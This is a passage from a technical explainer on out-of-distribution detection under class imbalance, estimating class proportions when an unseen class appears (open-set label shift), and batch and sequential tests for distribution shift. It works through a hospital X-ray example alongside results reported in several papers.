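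Other methods add information from outside the rare classes. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) start from a pretrained network's features and connect images in a graph. A second network uses these connections to refine the features, so that a rare-class image's representation also draws on related images. They report that this significantly improves detection, including on the rare classes, where earlier methods performed poorly.

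For medical images, *MARVEL* (2026) combines several classifiers suited to different class proportions with a separate outlier detector. An earlier approach in medicine used rare diseases as stand-ins for outliers during training. That makes sense if every rare disease should go to a specialist, but it would worsen the first error for a hospital that wants its network to recognise rare diseases.

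### Correcting a detector after training

Jiang and colleagues propose two changes that correct existing scores using the class proportions in the training data, without retraining the network or adding outliers. They argue that maximum softmax and similar scores rate an input as most unfamiliar when the network gives every class equal probability, but a network trained on imbalanced classes should output the training proportions for unfamiliar inputs.

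The first replaces the uniform distribution with the class proportions. Maximum softmax becomes:

S(x) = −max_y [p(y | x) − p(y)]

The same replacement works for GradNorm, a detector that measures the gradient of the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output, with respect to the network's weights. A small gradient means the output is already close to uniform and the input is probably unfamiliar. The modified version uses the class proportions in place of the uniform distribution.

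The second change is for scores that don't explicitly use a uniform distribution, such as energy and ODIN. It multiplies the original familiarity score by 1 − cos(p(· | x), p(·)), where the cosine measures how similar the network's output is to the class proportions. An input therefore counts as less familiar when its output is close to those proportions.

Jiang and colleagues tested both with a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-LT-a8, the most imbalanced of seven subsets of ImageNet. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene datasets SUN and Places. The table gives averages over these four datasets.

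| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, modified | FPR95, original | FPR95, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (replaced) | 0.600 | 0.607 | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| GradNorm (replaced) | 0.713 | 0.761 | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| ODIN (reweighted) | 0.607 | 0.777 | 95.5% | 72.7% |
| Energy (reweighted) | 0.599 | 0.730 | 95.3% | 78.8% |

The improvement depended partly on which classes were rare. When Jiang and colleagues drew ten new datasets with randomly chosen rare classes, the modified GradNorm lowered the average FPR95 from 75.6% to 69.7%, a drop of about 6 points instead of 10. The original maximum softmax score barely works here, and subtracting the class proportions hardly changes it, probably because most of the 1,000 proportions are tiny.

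### Do networks output the class proportions on unfamiliar inputs?

These scores are based on a theorem. If an OOD input X_out and a known label Y_in are independent, then P(Y_in = y | X_out = x) = P(Y_in = y). This is just the definition of independence. Jiang and colleagues then equate the left side with the network's softmax output for x.

A photograph of an unseen animal has no label among the known classes, so Y_in can only be the label of some other image. We learn nothing about that label from the photograph, so it is reasonable to treat the two as independent. But the last step doesn't follow, because the network doesn't estimate the probability of Y_in given the photograph. It has learned how labels depend on features in known images, and it applies what it learned to every input. A wolf shares many features with dogs, so a network trained on dogs and aeroplanes will probably output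 a high probability of dog, even if aeroplanes were far more common in training.

Jiang and colleagues' results show that the theorem does not describe real networks. If it did, every OOD input would produce the same output, and detection would be almost trivial. When they used the cosine similarity alone as a detector, its AUROC averaged 0.777 on the original ImageNet-LT-a8. On the ten random versions, it averaged 0.720 for iNaturalist and only 0.515 for Textures, which is close to guessing.

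Training with outliers changes the output further. Liu and colleagues examined OOD images that three detectors caught on CIFAR10-LT. With outlier exposure, the average probability of the predicted class was between 11% and 16% for every class. Equal probabilities would be 10% each, whereas probabilities that matched the training proportions would be 40% for aeroplanes. These figures cover only the OOD images that this network detected. Its probabilities are nearly equal because its training loss is lower when they are. The network from an earlier study also contradicts the theorem, because it assigned most house numbers to a single CIFAR-100 class even though its training classes were balanced.

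The training proportions better describe inputs that carry little evidence for any known class, such as the ambiguous film at the start, than inputs from unseen classes that resemble particular known ones. With imbalanced CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the replacement lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax from 0.818 to 0.748, but reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.854. When the datasets were swapped, the energy score's AUROC hardly changed.

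### Training or deployment proportions?

The right reference distribution for uninformative inputs depends on whether the detector uses the network's original or corrected probabilities. When a film contains no evidence about the class, the X-ray network outputs the training proportions, regardless of where the hospital uses it. The Bayes correction then converts these to the deployment proportions. The hospital should therefore compare original outputs with the training proportions and corrected outputs with the deployment proportions.

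Subtracting the training proportions can still treat classes unequally. A film that is certainly healthy gets a familiarity value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the highest possible for that class. A film with a 30% probability of pneumonia gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the more ambiguous film seems more familiar. Dividing by the proportions has a similar effect. On ImageNet-LT-a8, it raised the AUROC of maximum softmax from 0.640 to 0.818 for iNaturalist but lowered it from 0.666 to 0.578 for SUN.

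The modified GradNorm also favours rare classes, as the AUROC figures for head and tail classes show.

| OOD images | Head, original | Head, modified | Tail, original | Tail, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.825 | 0.934 |
| SUN | 0.731 | 0.681 | 0.751 | 0.818 |
| Places | 0.689 | 0.617 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| Textures | 0.516 | 0.526 | 0.586 | 0.694 |

A balanced test gives the many small classes most of the weight, so the overall result improves on all four sets. The result could differ in deployment. For example, if 90% of known images came from head classes and 10% from tail classes, the modification would lower AUROC on SUN from about 0.73 to 0.70.

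The factor r(x) uses the class proportions in both training and deployment, through the importance weights. If the deployment data have the same long tail as the training data, every weight is 1 and the odds need no correction. If the classes are equally common in deployment, r(x) gives the adjustment that COCL makes. Scores that use only the training proportions make the same correction in both cases, and a benchmark that always tests on balanced classes covers only the second.

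## Can class proportions be estimated when the data contain an unseen class?

An operator can estimate class proportions when the data contain an unseen class, but only by assuming something about what that class looks like or supplying examples that resemble it. The estimators described earlier do neither, so they count members of the unseen class as members of the known classes.

Suppose 20% of the clinic's films show a new disease, and the network labels 90% of those as pneumonia. The known classes keep their old ratio of nine to one, so out of 1,000 films, 720 are healthy, 80 show pneumonia and 200 show the new disease. The network labels 36 + 64 + 180 = 280 of them as pneumonia. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which inverts the confusion matrix, then gives a pneumonia share of (0.28 − 0.05)/0.75, or 31%.

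Pneumonia's true share is 8% of all films and 10% of the films from known classes. With an estimate of 31%, the Bayes correction would multiply every patient's odds of pneumonia by about four, although the odds among films from known classes haven't changed. A film's 25% probability of pneumonia would rise to 57%, and the network would predict pneumonia.

In general, if ρ is the known share, q is the share of pneumonia among the known films, and the network labels a fraction s of the new-disease films as pneumonia, the BBSE estimate is:

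q̂ = ρq + (1 − ρ)(s − 0.05)/0.75

If the network labels 90% of new-disease films as pneumonia, each one counts as 1.13 pneumonia films on average. If it labels only 5% of them as pneumonia, each counts as a healthy film and the estimate falls to 8%. The estimate is right only if the network labels 12.5% of them as pneumonia, the same rate as for films from the known classes. Collecting more films doesn't reduce the error. Maximum likelihood has the same problem because it also divides every film among the known classes.

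### Why filtering the films first is circular

Removing the films that an OOD detector flags before estimating the proportions can still leave a large error. Suppose the detector flags 3% of healthy films and 23% of pneumonia films, as before, and 60% of the new-disease films. Removing these films, about 160 in total, leaves 698 healthy ones, 62 with pneumonia and 80 with the new disease. If the network's labelling rates are the same for the remaining films, BBSE now gives 18% pneumonia, but the true share among the remaining films from the known classes is 8%.

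To do better, the hospital would need to know how many of the 160 flagged films are false alarms. That depends on the pneumonia share, because the detector flags pneumonia films more often than healthy ones. The false-alarm rate is 5% if 10% of known films show pneumonia, and rises to 9% if 31% do. But the pneumonia share is what the hospital is trying to estimate. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) call this a "cyclic dependency" in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*.

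The hospital could try to solve for everything at once. If H, P and N are the shares of healthy, pneumonia and new-disease films, then H + P + N = 1 and:

0.05H + 0.80P + 0.90N = 0.28 (labelled pneumonia)

0.03H + 0.23P + 0.60N = 0.16 (flagged by the detector)

The solution is 72%, 8% and 20%, which is correct. The hospital can measure the rates for healthy and pneumonia films on its source data, but not the 0.90 and 0.60, which are rates for a disease it has never seen. Another detector would add an equation, but also another unknown rate.

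### Open-set label shift

Open-set label shift, as Garg and colleagues define it, is label shift among the known classes plus one class that is absent from the source. The density of target inputs is the mixture that BCOPS also assumes:

q(x) = ρ Σ_y q(y) p(x | y) + (1 − ρ) p_out(x)

q(y) is the share of class y among the known inputs, and p_out is the density of the new class. The new class can include several unseen diseases, since the definition places no limits on p_out. The aim is to estimate ρ and every q(y), and to build a classifier with an extra output for the new class. If ρ is 1, the problem is ordinary label shift.

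Without further assumptions, the problem has no unique solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* by showing that any fraction of the examples from the known classes can be counted as part of the new class. The clinic's 1,000 films could equally consist of 360 healthy films, 40 with pneumonia and 600 with a new disease, 400 of which look exactly like healthy lungs or pneumonia. The density q(x) is the same for both breakdowns, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which is correct.

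Even the ratio between the known classes is uncertain. If half of the healthy-looking films show the new disease and all the pneumonia-looking films do show pneumonia, pneumonia makes up 80 of the 440 films from the known classes, or 18%.

The films do set an upper limit on each known class, because a class can't account for more films of any kind than the target contains:

ρ q(y) ≤ q(x) / p(x | y) for every x

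Suppose a pattern appears in 25% of pneumonia films and 2% of the target films. Pneumonia can then make up at most 8% of the target. If only pneumonia produces the pattern, pneumonia's share is exactly 8%.

### Conditions that make the answer unique

Garg and colleagues state three conditions on the new class:

- Weak positivity: there is a region of inputs where the new class never occurs, and where the known classes differ enough to determine their shares. Formally, the matrix of p(x | y) over that region has full column rank.
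- Strong positivity: within such a region, each known class also has some inputs that no other class produces.
- Separability: the new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and the matrix has full column rank. The known classes may overlap with each other.

Weak positivity is necessary when every class is present in the target, but it isn't sufficient. In an invented example with five patterns, two different explanations fit the same pattern counts in 100 target films.

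| Pattern | Share of healthy films | Share of pneumonia films | Target films | New-disease films, if 50 are healthy and 30 pneumonia | New-disease films, if 30 are healthy and 50 pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 20% | 30% | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Both explanations satisfy weak positivity. If the hospital knew that the new disease never causes patterns A and B, it could work out the shares of the known classes from those two rows, and likewise for C and D. But it can't tell from the films which patterns the disease never causes.

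Either strong positivity or separability is enough to identify the class proportions, and neither condition implies the other. Under strong positivity, the hospital can estimate each known class's proportion from films that only that class produces, as with the pneumonia pattern above. Under separability, it can estimate the proportions of all the known classes jointly from the films that resemble the source data. The new disease's proportion is whatever remains. Subtracting the known classes' contributions from q(x) gives the new class's density, and Bayes' rule gives the ideal classifier.

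For X-rays, strong positivity is plausible for pneumonia if some films show textbook cases. It is less plausible for healthy lungs, since a disease may not be visible in its early stages. If 40 of the 200 new-disease patients have normal-looking films, separability also fails, and even a perfect estimator would give 760 healthy patients and 160 with the new disease.

### PULSE: reducing the problem to two classes

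Methods for open-set label shift borrow from positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which is open-set label shift with a single known class. In PU learning, the learner has labelled examples of that class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of positives and everything else.

The direct approach solves one PU problem per known class. It estimates the share of pneumonia films by treating pneumonia as the positive class and everything else as negative, then does the same for healthy films. The new class's estimated share is whatever remains. Garg and colleagues found that this works poorly with many classes because the estimates tend to be too high and the errors add up. With 100 known classes, overestimating each share by 0.3 percentage points would lower the estimate for the new class by 30 points.

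Their own method, PULSE, solves a single PU problem after correcting for label shift among the known classes:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled source data.
2. It estimates the relative proportions of the known classes. For each class, it finds a threshold above which the classifier's confidence in that class is almost always right. It then divides the share of target inputs above the threshold by the share of that class's source examples above it. It rescales the results to sum to one.
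3. It resamples the source data in those proportions, so that the source resembles the known part of the target.
4. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to separate the resampled source from the new class, and estimates the new class's share.
5. It combines the two networks. If d(x) is the discriminator's probability that an input is familiar, the probability of known class y is d(x) times the Bayes-corrected probability of y. The probability of the new class is 1 − d(x).

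The second step uses best bin estimation. Suppose 30% of pneumonia films in the source get a pneumonia probability above 99%, and 2.4% of target films do. The estimated pneumonia share is 2.4/30, or 8%. If the same calculation gives 72% for healthy films, rescaling the two shares to sum to 100% gives 10% and 90%. Rescaling discards the information about the new class, so errors in the separate estimates don't accumulate in that class's share.

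This step avoids the circularity because it uses only the films where the network is most confident. New-disease films that get very high scores can still distort the estimate. If 5% of them exceed the 99% threshold, the share of target films above it rises to 3.4%, and the relative estimate for pneumonia rises from 10% to 13.6%. That is much better than BBSE's 31%, but deep networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, so more than 5% could exceed the threshold.

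In the fourth step, the discriminator has no labelled examples of the new disease, so PULSE uses the target films that best fit the label "new" as examples. If the estimated new share is 20%, it leaves out the worst-fitting 80% in each pass through the data. Labelling every target film as new would mislabel 80% of them, and a large network can memorise the wrong labels. PULSE re-estimates the share as training proceeds, again with best bin estimation.

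Garg and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if every known class has a threshold above which all inputs truly belong to it. With K known classes, n source examples and m target inputs, the total error in the proportions is at most on the order of:

√(K³ log K / n) + √(K² log K / m)

If the number of classes doubles, the same guarantee requires about eight times as many source examples and four times as many target inputs. The proof that the discriminator's training procedure finds the best classifier applies only to a linear model on unlimited, perfectly separable Gaussian data.

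### How well PULSE works

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text and biological measurements. They chose some classes at random to serve as the new class and split the examples of each remaining class randomly between source and target, so the distribution within each of these classes was the same in both. The table shows averages over three runs on the two CIFAR datasets. "Source-versus-target classifier" means a network trained to distinguish source data from target data, with no correction for label shift.

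| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | New images recognised | Error in new share | CIFAR-100: accuracy | New images recognised | Error in new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted classifier | 67.1% | – | – | 46.6% | – | – |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 47.4% | 30.6% | 33.1 points | 45.8% | 39.1% | 4.6 points |
| One PU problem per class | 83.6% | 98.9% | 3.6 points | 36.3% | 99.1% | 29.8 points |
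| PULSE | 86.1% | 88.4% | 0.8 points | 63.4% | 63.5% | 7.8 points |

The unadapted classifier has no output for the new class, so it misclassifies every image from that class. These images made up about 22% of the CIFAR-10 target data, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 78%. Much of PULSE's 19-point gain comes from being able to predict the new class. Solving one PU problem per class recognises nearly all images from the new class, but on CIFAR-100 it correctly classifies only 22.6% of images from known classes.

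PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. It raised accuracy over the unadapted classifier from 41.4% to 48.9% on DermNet, a collection of skin disease photographs, and from 70.0% to 79.1% on BreakHis, a collection of breast tumour images. Its estimates of the unseen class's share were less consistent, and on CIFAR-100 the source-versus-target classifier's estimate was closer to the true share.

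Older methods for open-set domain adaptation, which allow both new classes and other changes in the data, did much worse. One of them, DANCE, reached 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100 but recognised only 14.5% and 1.2% of the images from the new class. Garg and colleagues partly blame the fixed uncertainty thresholds these methods use to reject inputs, since the best threshold depends on the dataset and on the new class's share. They ran the methods with default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

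In the main experiments, the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the target data. An unseen disease would usually be much rarer. On the skin photographs, PULSE's error in estimating the new class's share was 4.3 percentage points, which would be more than twice the share of a disease found in 2% of patients. PULSE also needs a batch of target data and retraining for each target, and it gives no margin of error.

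### Using a detector and reference examples

*Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require retraining the classifier. It combines the existing classifier, which gives p(y | x, ID), with an existing OOD detector, whose output is converted to a probability h(x) that the input is ID.

The method also needs a reference set of OOD examples to measure how the models respond to unfamiliar inputs. These measurements are the numbers the hospital lacked in the two equations above. The method assumes that OOD inputs in the target data have the same distribution as those in the reference set, which extends the label shift assumption to the unseen class.

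The estimation has three stages. The first finds the mix of known and OOD inputs that the detector's probabilities imply, since a probability of being ID makes sense only relative to some mix. Call the known share of that mix ρ_s. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average over the mix must equal ρ_s, so:

ρ_s = μ_0 / (1 − μ_1 + μ_0)

Here μ_1 is the detector's average output on source data, and μ_0 is its average output on the reference set. If μ_1 is 0.9 and μ_0 is 0.2, for example, ρ_s is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%.

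The second stage estimates the target's known share ρ and its class proportions together, by maximising the joint likelihood of the target inputs:

L = Π_i [ (ρ/ρ_s) h(x_i) r(x_i) + ((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ_s)) (1 − h(x_i)) ]

The factor r(x) = Σ_y w(y) p(y | x, ID) adjusts an OOD score for label shift. In effect, the method treats "OOD" as one more class, with probability 1 − h(x), and multiplies the probabilities of the known classes by h(x), so it can use the same EM algorithm as for ordinary label shift. Ye and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a maximum likelihood estimate. They also offer a version with a Dirichlet prior on the known classes.

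The third stage corrects ρ for the detector's mistakes, because real detectors rarely give calibrated probabilities. If the detector's average output on the target is ρ̂, the corrected share is:

ρ* = (ρ̂ − μ_0) / (μ_1 − μ_0)

This is the BBSE formula for two classes, "ID" and "OOD". Its error is proportional to 1/|μ_1 − μ_0|, so the formula needs a detector that separates the two classes well. Ye and colleagues apply a correction of this form to the estimate from the second stage.

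The correction is guaranteed to work only if the detector's average output is the same for every known class or the class proportions haven't changed. Neither condition holds for the X-ray detector during an outbreak, because it accepts 97% of healthy films but only 77% of pneumonia films, and the outbreak changes the class proportions. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of source films and 40% of reference films. In the 50/50 clinic, which has no new disease, it accepts 87%. The formula gives ρ* = (0.87 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 85%, so the clinic would conclude that about 15% of its patients have an unseen disease.

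If the detector outputs only yes or no, the likelihood splits into two separate parts, and the estimated class proportions depend only on the inputs that the detector accepts. This is equivalent to discarding the rejected inputs and running ordinary EM on the rest, so every OOD input that the detector misses distorts the estimate. The third stage corrects ρ but not this distortion.

### Errors on CIFAR and ImageNet-200

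Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and combined each with five existing OOD detectors. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated importance weights for two of these detectors, maximum logit and OpenMax. OpenMax models the typical features of each class. In these tests, the most common known class was 100 times as common as the rarest, and the OOD images were "near" ones, which resemble the known classes. The ratios in the table are of OOD images to known ones.

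| Method | CIFAR-10, 1:1 | CIFAR-10, 1:10 | CIFAR-100, 1:1 | CIFAR-100, 1:10 | ImageNet-200, 1:1 | ImageNet-200, 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no shift | 1.540 | 1.540 | 1.405 | 1.405 | 1.405 | 1.405 |
| BBSE | 0.418 | 0.011 | 0.850 | 0.173 | 0.735 | 0.132 |
| EM | 0.388 | 0.010 | 1.100 | 0.132 | 1.272 | 0.146 |
| New method, OpenMax | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.511 | 0.081 | 0.820 | 0.035 |
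| New method, maximum logit | 0.067 | 0.009 | 0.415 | 0.126 | 0.217 | 0.079 |

Inputs from an unseen class greatly increase the errors of BBSE and EM. On CIFAR-10, BBSE's error is almost 40 times as large when the ratio of unseen-class to known-class inputs is 1:1 as when it is 1:10. The new method reduces the error in most cases, but the best detector to use with it varies. On ImageNet-200, the new method with OpenMax has the lowest error of the four estimators at 1:10 but a higher error than BBSE at 1:1.

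A poor detector can add more error than the OOD inputs themselves. On CIFAR-10 at 1:10, the error with ASH, a detector that prunes some of the network's internal features, was 0.359, more than 30 times that of BBSE. When there are few OOD inputs, an operator with an unreliable detector may do better to ignore those inputs.

"Far" OOD images, which look nothing like the known classes, caused larger errors on CIFAR-100. At a ratio of 1:1 and with a mild shift among the known classes, EM's error was about 9.7 and BBSE's 4.1. The new method's error ranged from 1.0 to 2.2, depending on the detector. Every method did worse than assuming no shift, which gave an error of 0.43. One likely reason is that a network often assigns most unfamiliar images to a few classes, which makes those classes seem far more common than they are.

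Better estimates of the class proportions had little effect on classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, correcting a model with them changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the largest gains were about 1.7 points.

### How much depends on the reference set

Ye and colleagues made their reference sets by blending source images with random noise, so they needed no real OOD data. They gave the noise a weight of 10% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on the other datasets. They also varied the weight on CIFAR-100 from 10% to 50%, using OpenMax as the detector. The results for near OOD images stayed fairly stable, with errors between 0.034 and 0.043 at a 1:10 ratio and a mild shift. For far OOD images at a 1:1 ratio, however, raising the weight from 10% to 20% increased the error from 2.15 to 3.10.

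That comparison varied the amount of noise but not the kind of reference image. A noisy X-ray of healthy lungs may have little in common with an X-ray of a new disease, and a mismatch can distort all the estimates. Suppose the hospital's detector flags 90% of the reference films but only 60% of the films showing the new disease. Using 0.90 instead of 0.60 in the second equation for the clinic gives a new-disease share of 11% rather than 20%. It also puts pneumonia at 21% of the known films, twice the true figure.

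A hospital could instead use films of real diseases that the network doesn't cover, such as tuberculosis or lung cancer. These may resemble the next unseen disease more closely than noise does, though the hospital can't confirm this before the disease appears.

### Allowing the new class to overlap with known ones

Liu and colleagues make a different assumption, which requires neither reference examples nor inputs that belong to only one class. They assume that the density of every class, including the new one, is related to that of a baseline class, such as healthy, by a simple formula:

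p(x | k) = p(x | baseline) · exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and α_k and β_k are constants to estimate. This density ratio model is semiparametric because the ratios between class densities have a fixed form, while the baseline density can take any shape. For example, normal distributions with equal variance satisfy it exactly. If the baseline has mean 0, another class has mean μ, and both have variance 1, the ratio of that class's density to the baseline density is exp(μx − μ²/2).

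Bell curves never reach zero, so the new class overlaps with the known ones everywhere, and both strong positivity and separability fail. But the model rules out the alternative explanations that made the problem unsolvable, because moving some healthy and pneumonia films into the new class would make its density ratio a sum of several exponentials, which doesn't fit the formula. Liu and colleagues prove that all the proportions are identifiable if the classes have different β_k, the new class is present and the features are not redundant.

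They estimate the model with another version of EM that includes the new class. Its M-step also updates α_k and β_k by fitting a weighted logistic regression to the combined source and target data. The algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so they recommend running it from several starting points.

The method also gives confidence intervals for each class's share. It refits the model with the share fixed at each possible value, and the 95% interval contains the values for which twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84. Liu and colleagues believe these are the first valid intervals for open-set label shift. The theory requires the new class to be present, so the intervals can't be used to test for its presence.

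One simulation used three known classes and one unseen class, all with six-dimensional normal distributions, and had 1,200 training examples and 1,200 test examples. The unseen class made up 40% of the test set. Over 1,000 repetitions, the new method's typical error in estimating that share was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for PULSE. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time. Its classification accuracy was 71.5%, about 7% higher than PULSE's. The simulated data fit the density ratio model exactly and violate PULSE's assumption, so they favour the new method.

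A test on real data used 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, described by 20 features such as memory size and weight. The most expensive phones served as the new class.

| Price range | True share | Density ratio model (95% interval) | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% (18.5–23.0%) | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% (16.6–21.0%) | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% (17.0–21.4%) | 36.8% |
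| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% (38.7–44.2%) | 38.8% |

PULSE estimated the share of the new class about as well as the density ratio model did, but got the known classes badly wrong. Accuracy on held-out phones was 94.5% for the density ratio model and 78.9% for PULSE.

Liu and colleagues also tested a method that takes the class proportions as given. Its accuracy in the simulation fell markedly when they supplied the wrong proportions for the known classes. A hospital with reliable records of how common each disease is could use such a method, but old records would be unreliable during an outbreak.

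The density ratio model gives good estimates only if its formula is roughly right. If two new diseases appear together, each may fit the formula even if their mixture does not. PULSE allows any such mixture, provided the known classes have some inputs that the unseen class never produces. The density ratio model also depends on the features it is given. Liu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained network's features for images, but their experiments used at most 20 features, and they leave large feature sets to future work. So far, the evidence for the model comes from small tables of data, not medical images.

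### When the known classes change in other ways too

All three methods assume that films within each known class look the same as before. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, show that strong positivity is no longer enough if that assumption fails. They prove that any algorithm has an expected error of at least 50% in some cases that satisfy strong positivity and that some classifier could solve perfectly. For example, if a new scanner can alter films of known classes in any way, a group of unusual films might show the new disease or just pneumonia as the new scanner records it.

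CoLOR estimates the new class's share by relying on separability. The new class must not look like anything in the source data, and the known classes may change only in ways that don't produce kinds of input missing from the source. CoLOR trains a network with several detectors, each for a different possible share of the new class, and picks the one that flags the most target inputs while flagging fewer than 1% of held-out source inputs. The share of target inputs that it flags is the estimate.

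The limit on source inputs matters because a network trained only to distinguish source from target may learn the wrong difference. If most target films come from a new scanner and only a few show a new disease, the scanner is the easier difference to learn. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this can happen in a linear model with one known class. When the new class is rare and its signal is weak compared with the change in the known class, the ordinary approach is likely to have an AUROC below 0.5, while a simplified version of CoLOR is likely to exceed 0.9.

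They also tested CoLOR on photographs and product reviews, changing the mix of subtypes within the known classes or the balance of positive and negative reviews. They report that it significantly outperformed existing methods, even when the new class was small. In the scene photographs and the reviews, the new class averaged about 7% of the target data, which is closer to the share in a realistic disease outbreak than the shares in PULSE's main tests.

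CoLOR can still mistake a rare known subtype for a new class. Suppose children's X-rays make up 0.5% of the source but 10% of the target because the hospital has opened a children's ward. A detector could flag them all and stay within the 1% limit, so CoLOR might report a new disease in 10% of patients.

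## How can an operator tell label shift from the arrival of unfamiliar inputs?

An operator can compare a batch of unlabelled inputs with what label shift alone would produce, and a mismatch shows that something else has changed. A match doesn't prove label shift, because inputs from an unseen class can also produce one. The operator usually needs a few true labels or some knowledge of the site to tell the two apart.

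An OOD detector evaluates one input at a time, while a shift test checks whether a whole batch comes from the source distribution, so their results can differ. In the 50/50 outbreak, every film may look familiar even though the batch has clearly changed. A single film of an unseen disease among 1,000 hardly affects the batch, but the detector may flag it.

### Testing a batch

A simple way to test a batch of images is to compare the classifier's outputs on it with its outputs on source data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests. The most successful one applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class's softmax probability. The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

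Z = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of source inputs whose predicted probability for the class is at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share of target inputs. With K classes there are K tests, so the method reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K.

Suppose the X-ray network again outputs only two values, 64% or 2.3%, and the share of films it labels as pneumonia rises from 12.5% to 28%. The largest gap is then 15.5 percentage points. With plenty of source films, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√m, where m is the number of target films. About 80 films would be enough, and a clinic that takes 50 a day would collect them in less than two days.

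Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by altering images, removing some or all images of one class, or both. The table shows how often the softmax test detected the shift.

| Shift | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class partly or wholly removed | 7% | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Moderate rotation, shifting and zoom | 67% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
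| Both | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all simulated shifts | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |

The first row shows the only pure label shift, and it is mild, since removing one of ten equally common classes raises each remaining class's share only from 10% to 11.1%. Using predicted labels instead of probabilities lowered the average detection rate at 10,000 images from 79% to 57%.

If label shift is the only possible change and the confusion matrix is invertible, a change in the outputs implies a change in the class proportions. But the second row shows that the same test also responds to altered images, so it is good at detecting that something has changed but poor at identifying what. The test also has difficulty detecting small groups of unusual inputs. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the test detected it in 44% of runs with 500 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest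 that outlier detection may suit such cases better.

### Watching a window of recent inputs

A deployed system can repeat a test on its latest inputs. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a fast test for this purpose. On source data, it finds ten confidence thresholds that should each accept at least a given share of inputs, from 10% to about 90%. It then measures how far the window falls short of those shares:

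V = (1/10) Σ_j max(0, b_j − ĉ_j)

Here b_j is the guaranteed share for threshold j and ĉ_j is the share of the window that passes it. A t-test checks whether V is above zero.

The test was fitted to 49,000 ImageNet images and tried on windows of 10 to 1,000 other images. The altered windows contained noise, rotations, adversarial changes or unfamiliar objects. With a ResNet-50 and windows of 50 images, the test distinguished altered windows from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Scoring each image separately and comparing the average scores worked less well. Even with windows of 1,000 images, maximum softmax reached an AUROC of only 0.88, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was almost perfect.

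None of these experiments changed only the class proportions, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues say they don't try to identify the type of shift. The statistic V also counts only falls in confidence, so it could stay at zero if pneumonia became rarer and the network was more confident about healthy films.

### Detecting a change as it happens

A test at the 5% level that runs once a day on unchanged data will raise about 18 false alarms a year. With sequential methods, the operator instead sets the average time between false alarms, and the method is designed to detect a real change as soon as possible after it starts.

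Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, adapt a classic method called CUSUM. It multiplies together the evidence from successive inputs:

R_t = max(1, R_{t−1}) · r(x_t)

The factor r(x) = Σ_y w(y) p(y | x), which adjusts an OOD score for label shift, is also the likelihood ratio between the new class mix and the old one. The method raises an alarm when R_t reaches a chosen threshold.

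When R tests for a change to the 50/50 clinic, each film with a 64% probability of pneumonia multiplies it by 3.4, and each film with a 2.3% probability multiplies it by 0.66. Before the outbreak, most films lower R, but the maximum in the formula keeps it from falling far below 1 as they accumulate. During the outbreak, R grows by about 32% per film on average, so it passes a threshold of 100 after roughly 17 films.

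Calculating the weights requires the new proportions, which the operator rarely knows, so Evans and G'Sell also average the evidence over a range of possible proportions. They tested both versions on records of 5,720 feverish children in three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the children estimated each patient's probability of dengue from symptoms and blood tests. They used the remaining records to simulate an outbreak in which dengue rose to 68% of patients.

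With an average of 500 patients between false alarms, both versions detected the outbreak after about 26 patients. Detection took 12 patients with the true diagnoses and 19 with a rapid antigen test. At 50 patients a day, however, that rate means a false alarm every ten days on average, and making false alarms rarer would delay detection further.

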